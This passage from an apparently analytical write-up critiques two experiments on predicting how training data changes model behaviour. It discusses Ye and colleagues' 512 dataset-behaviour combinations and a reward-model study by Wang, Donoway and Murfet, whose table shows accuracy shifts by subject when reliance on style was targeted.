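Ye and colleagues did collect data that could support a better test. They retrained the small model twice on each of the 64 datasets and measured all eight behaviours, giving 512 combinations of dataset and behaviour. About half of these count as induced. The scoring groups the rest together, whether the behaviour decreased or showed no clear change. If the scoring separated these cases and the behaviours started at intermediate rates, the same experiment would show whether forecasters can predict the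 sign of a change.

The second reward-model experiment comes closer to testing a response matrix, because Wang, Donoway and Murfet specified a direction for each quantity. For every subject, they aimed to raise the loss where style favoured the right answer and lower it where style favoured the wrong one. Accuracy should therefore have fallen in the first case and risen in the second.

| Subject | Size of requested change | Accuracy where style favours the right answer | Accuracy where style favours the wrong answer |
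| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 points | +12.1 points |
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Dangerous questions | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

All ten changes are in the requested direction, but their sizes have little to do with the sizes requested. Code had the largest target but one of the smallest responses, and its two changes are no larger than their standard errors. The ten signs are also far from independent, because a reward model that relies less on style will generally get worse in the first column and better in the second. One successful change could therefore produce most of the pattern.

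In the first experiment, which had only three quantities, one probably changed in the wrong direction. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also asked for a lower loss on comparisons where style favoured neither answer, yet accuracy on these comparisons fell by 1.5 points. This does not prove that the loss rose, because loss and accuracy can move in different directions. The request was harder to meet than the other two, because relying less on style does not by itself make a reward model better at comparing answers in the same style.
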